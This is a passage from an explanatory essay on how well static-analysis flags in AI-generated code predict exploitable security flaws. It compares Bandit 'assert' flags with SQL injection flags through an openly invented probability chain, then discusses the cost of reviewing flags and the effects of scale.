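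The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to the flags that passed the earlier steps. The steps are related. For example, reviewers might miss 80% of all smells but only 50% of those in code that handles visitors' input, because they read that code more carefully. Using 80% would then overestimate the risk.

The table tracks 10,000 flags of two kinds. All the percentages are invented for illustration. For `assert`, attacker control means that the statement is the only thing stopping an attacker and Python runs in the mode that skips it.

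| Step | "Assert used" | Flags left | SQL injection | Flags left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 99% | 9,900 | 70% | 7,000 |
| Reachable code | 20% | 1,980 | 60% | 4,200 |
| Attacker control | 1% | 20 | 40% | 1,680 |
| Deployed | 30% | 6 | 30% | 504 |
| Missed in review | 80% | 5 | 50% | 252 |

With these numbers, an SQL injection flag is about 50 times as likely as an `assert` flag to indicate an exploitable flaw, although `assert` flags are correct more often. Tools can flag `assert` statements with almost perfect precision because they are easy to recognise, but the statements rarely matter for security. Since `assert` made up three quarters of Bandit's flags in one training dataset, the total number of flags is a poor measure of how dangerous that dataset's code is.

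The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each of the five true percentages for SQL injection were a third lower than in the table, 33 flags would remain instead of 252. Hand-checks estimate the first step of the chain, TaintPup deals with part of the second, and attacks on running programs test the first three together. Nobody has followed one set of flags from AI-written code through every step, so there are no measured numbers for the whole product.

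The chain also covers only harm that comes through the flagged line, but a smell can be a sign of problems in the surrounding code. Someone who pastes a visitor's text into one database query may have done the same in places that no rule matches. Similarly, smelly classes in the projects that Palomba and colleagues studied had more bugs, whether or not the smells caused them.

### The case for counting smells anyway

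The main argument for smell counts is that an analyser can check a suggestion in seconds, before anyone has accepted it and without the rest of the program. Testing by attack requires a complete application and someone to design the attack. The labelling for TaintPup took about two and a half minutes per script, and it would be impossible to do this for every suggestion that millions of programmers receive.

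Whether a type of flag is worth reading depends on how many of those flags turn out to be harmless. In the invented example, a reviewer would read about 40 SQL injection flags to find one that would otherwise become an exploitable flaw. At two minutes each, that takes 80 minutes, which is little effort compared with the harm of a stolen customer database. For `assert`, finding one such flaw would mean reading about 2,100 flags over 70 hours. This difference is a reason to choose rules carefully rather than abandon static analysis.

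The other argument is that a tiny probability of harm per function, though reassuring for one programmer, can add up to many exploited flaws for a company whose product writes code for many programmers. Suppose programmers accept a billion AI-written functions in a year and one in 1,000 has an SQL injection flag. At the rates in the table, the million flags would include 25,200 exploitable flaws. If attackers used 1% of those, they would exploit about 250.

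This argument must account for the mistakes people would have made if they had written some of those functions themselves. The tool increases total harm only if it makes dangerous mistakes at a higher rate than people do or leads to more code. Both are plausible, since several comparisons found a higher rate of security flags and projects that adopted Cursor grew.

Scale also changes the kind of risk, because a popular model may repeat one mistake in thousands of programs, whereas programmers working separately make somewhat different mistakes. An attacker who learns to recognise the repeated mistake can search for all the affected programs at once. The repetition also makes prevention easier, because the model's developer can correct the pattern once, as GitHub tried to do with its 2023 filter, instead of persuading many programmers to change their habits.
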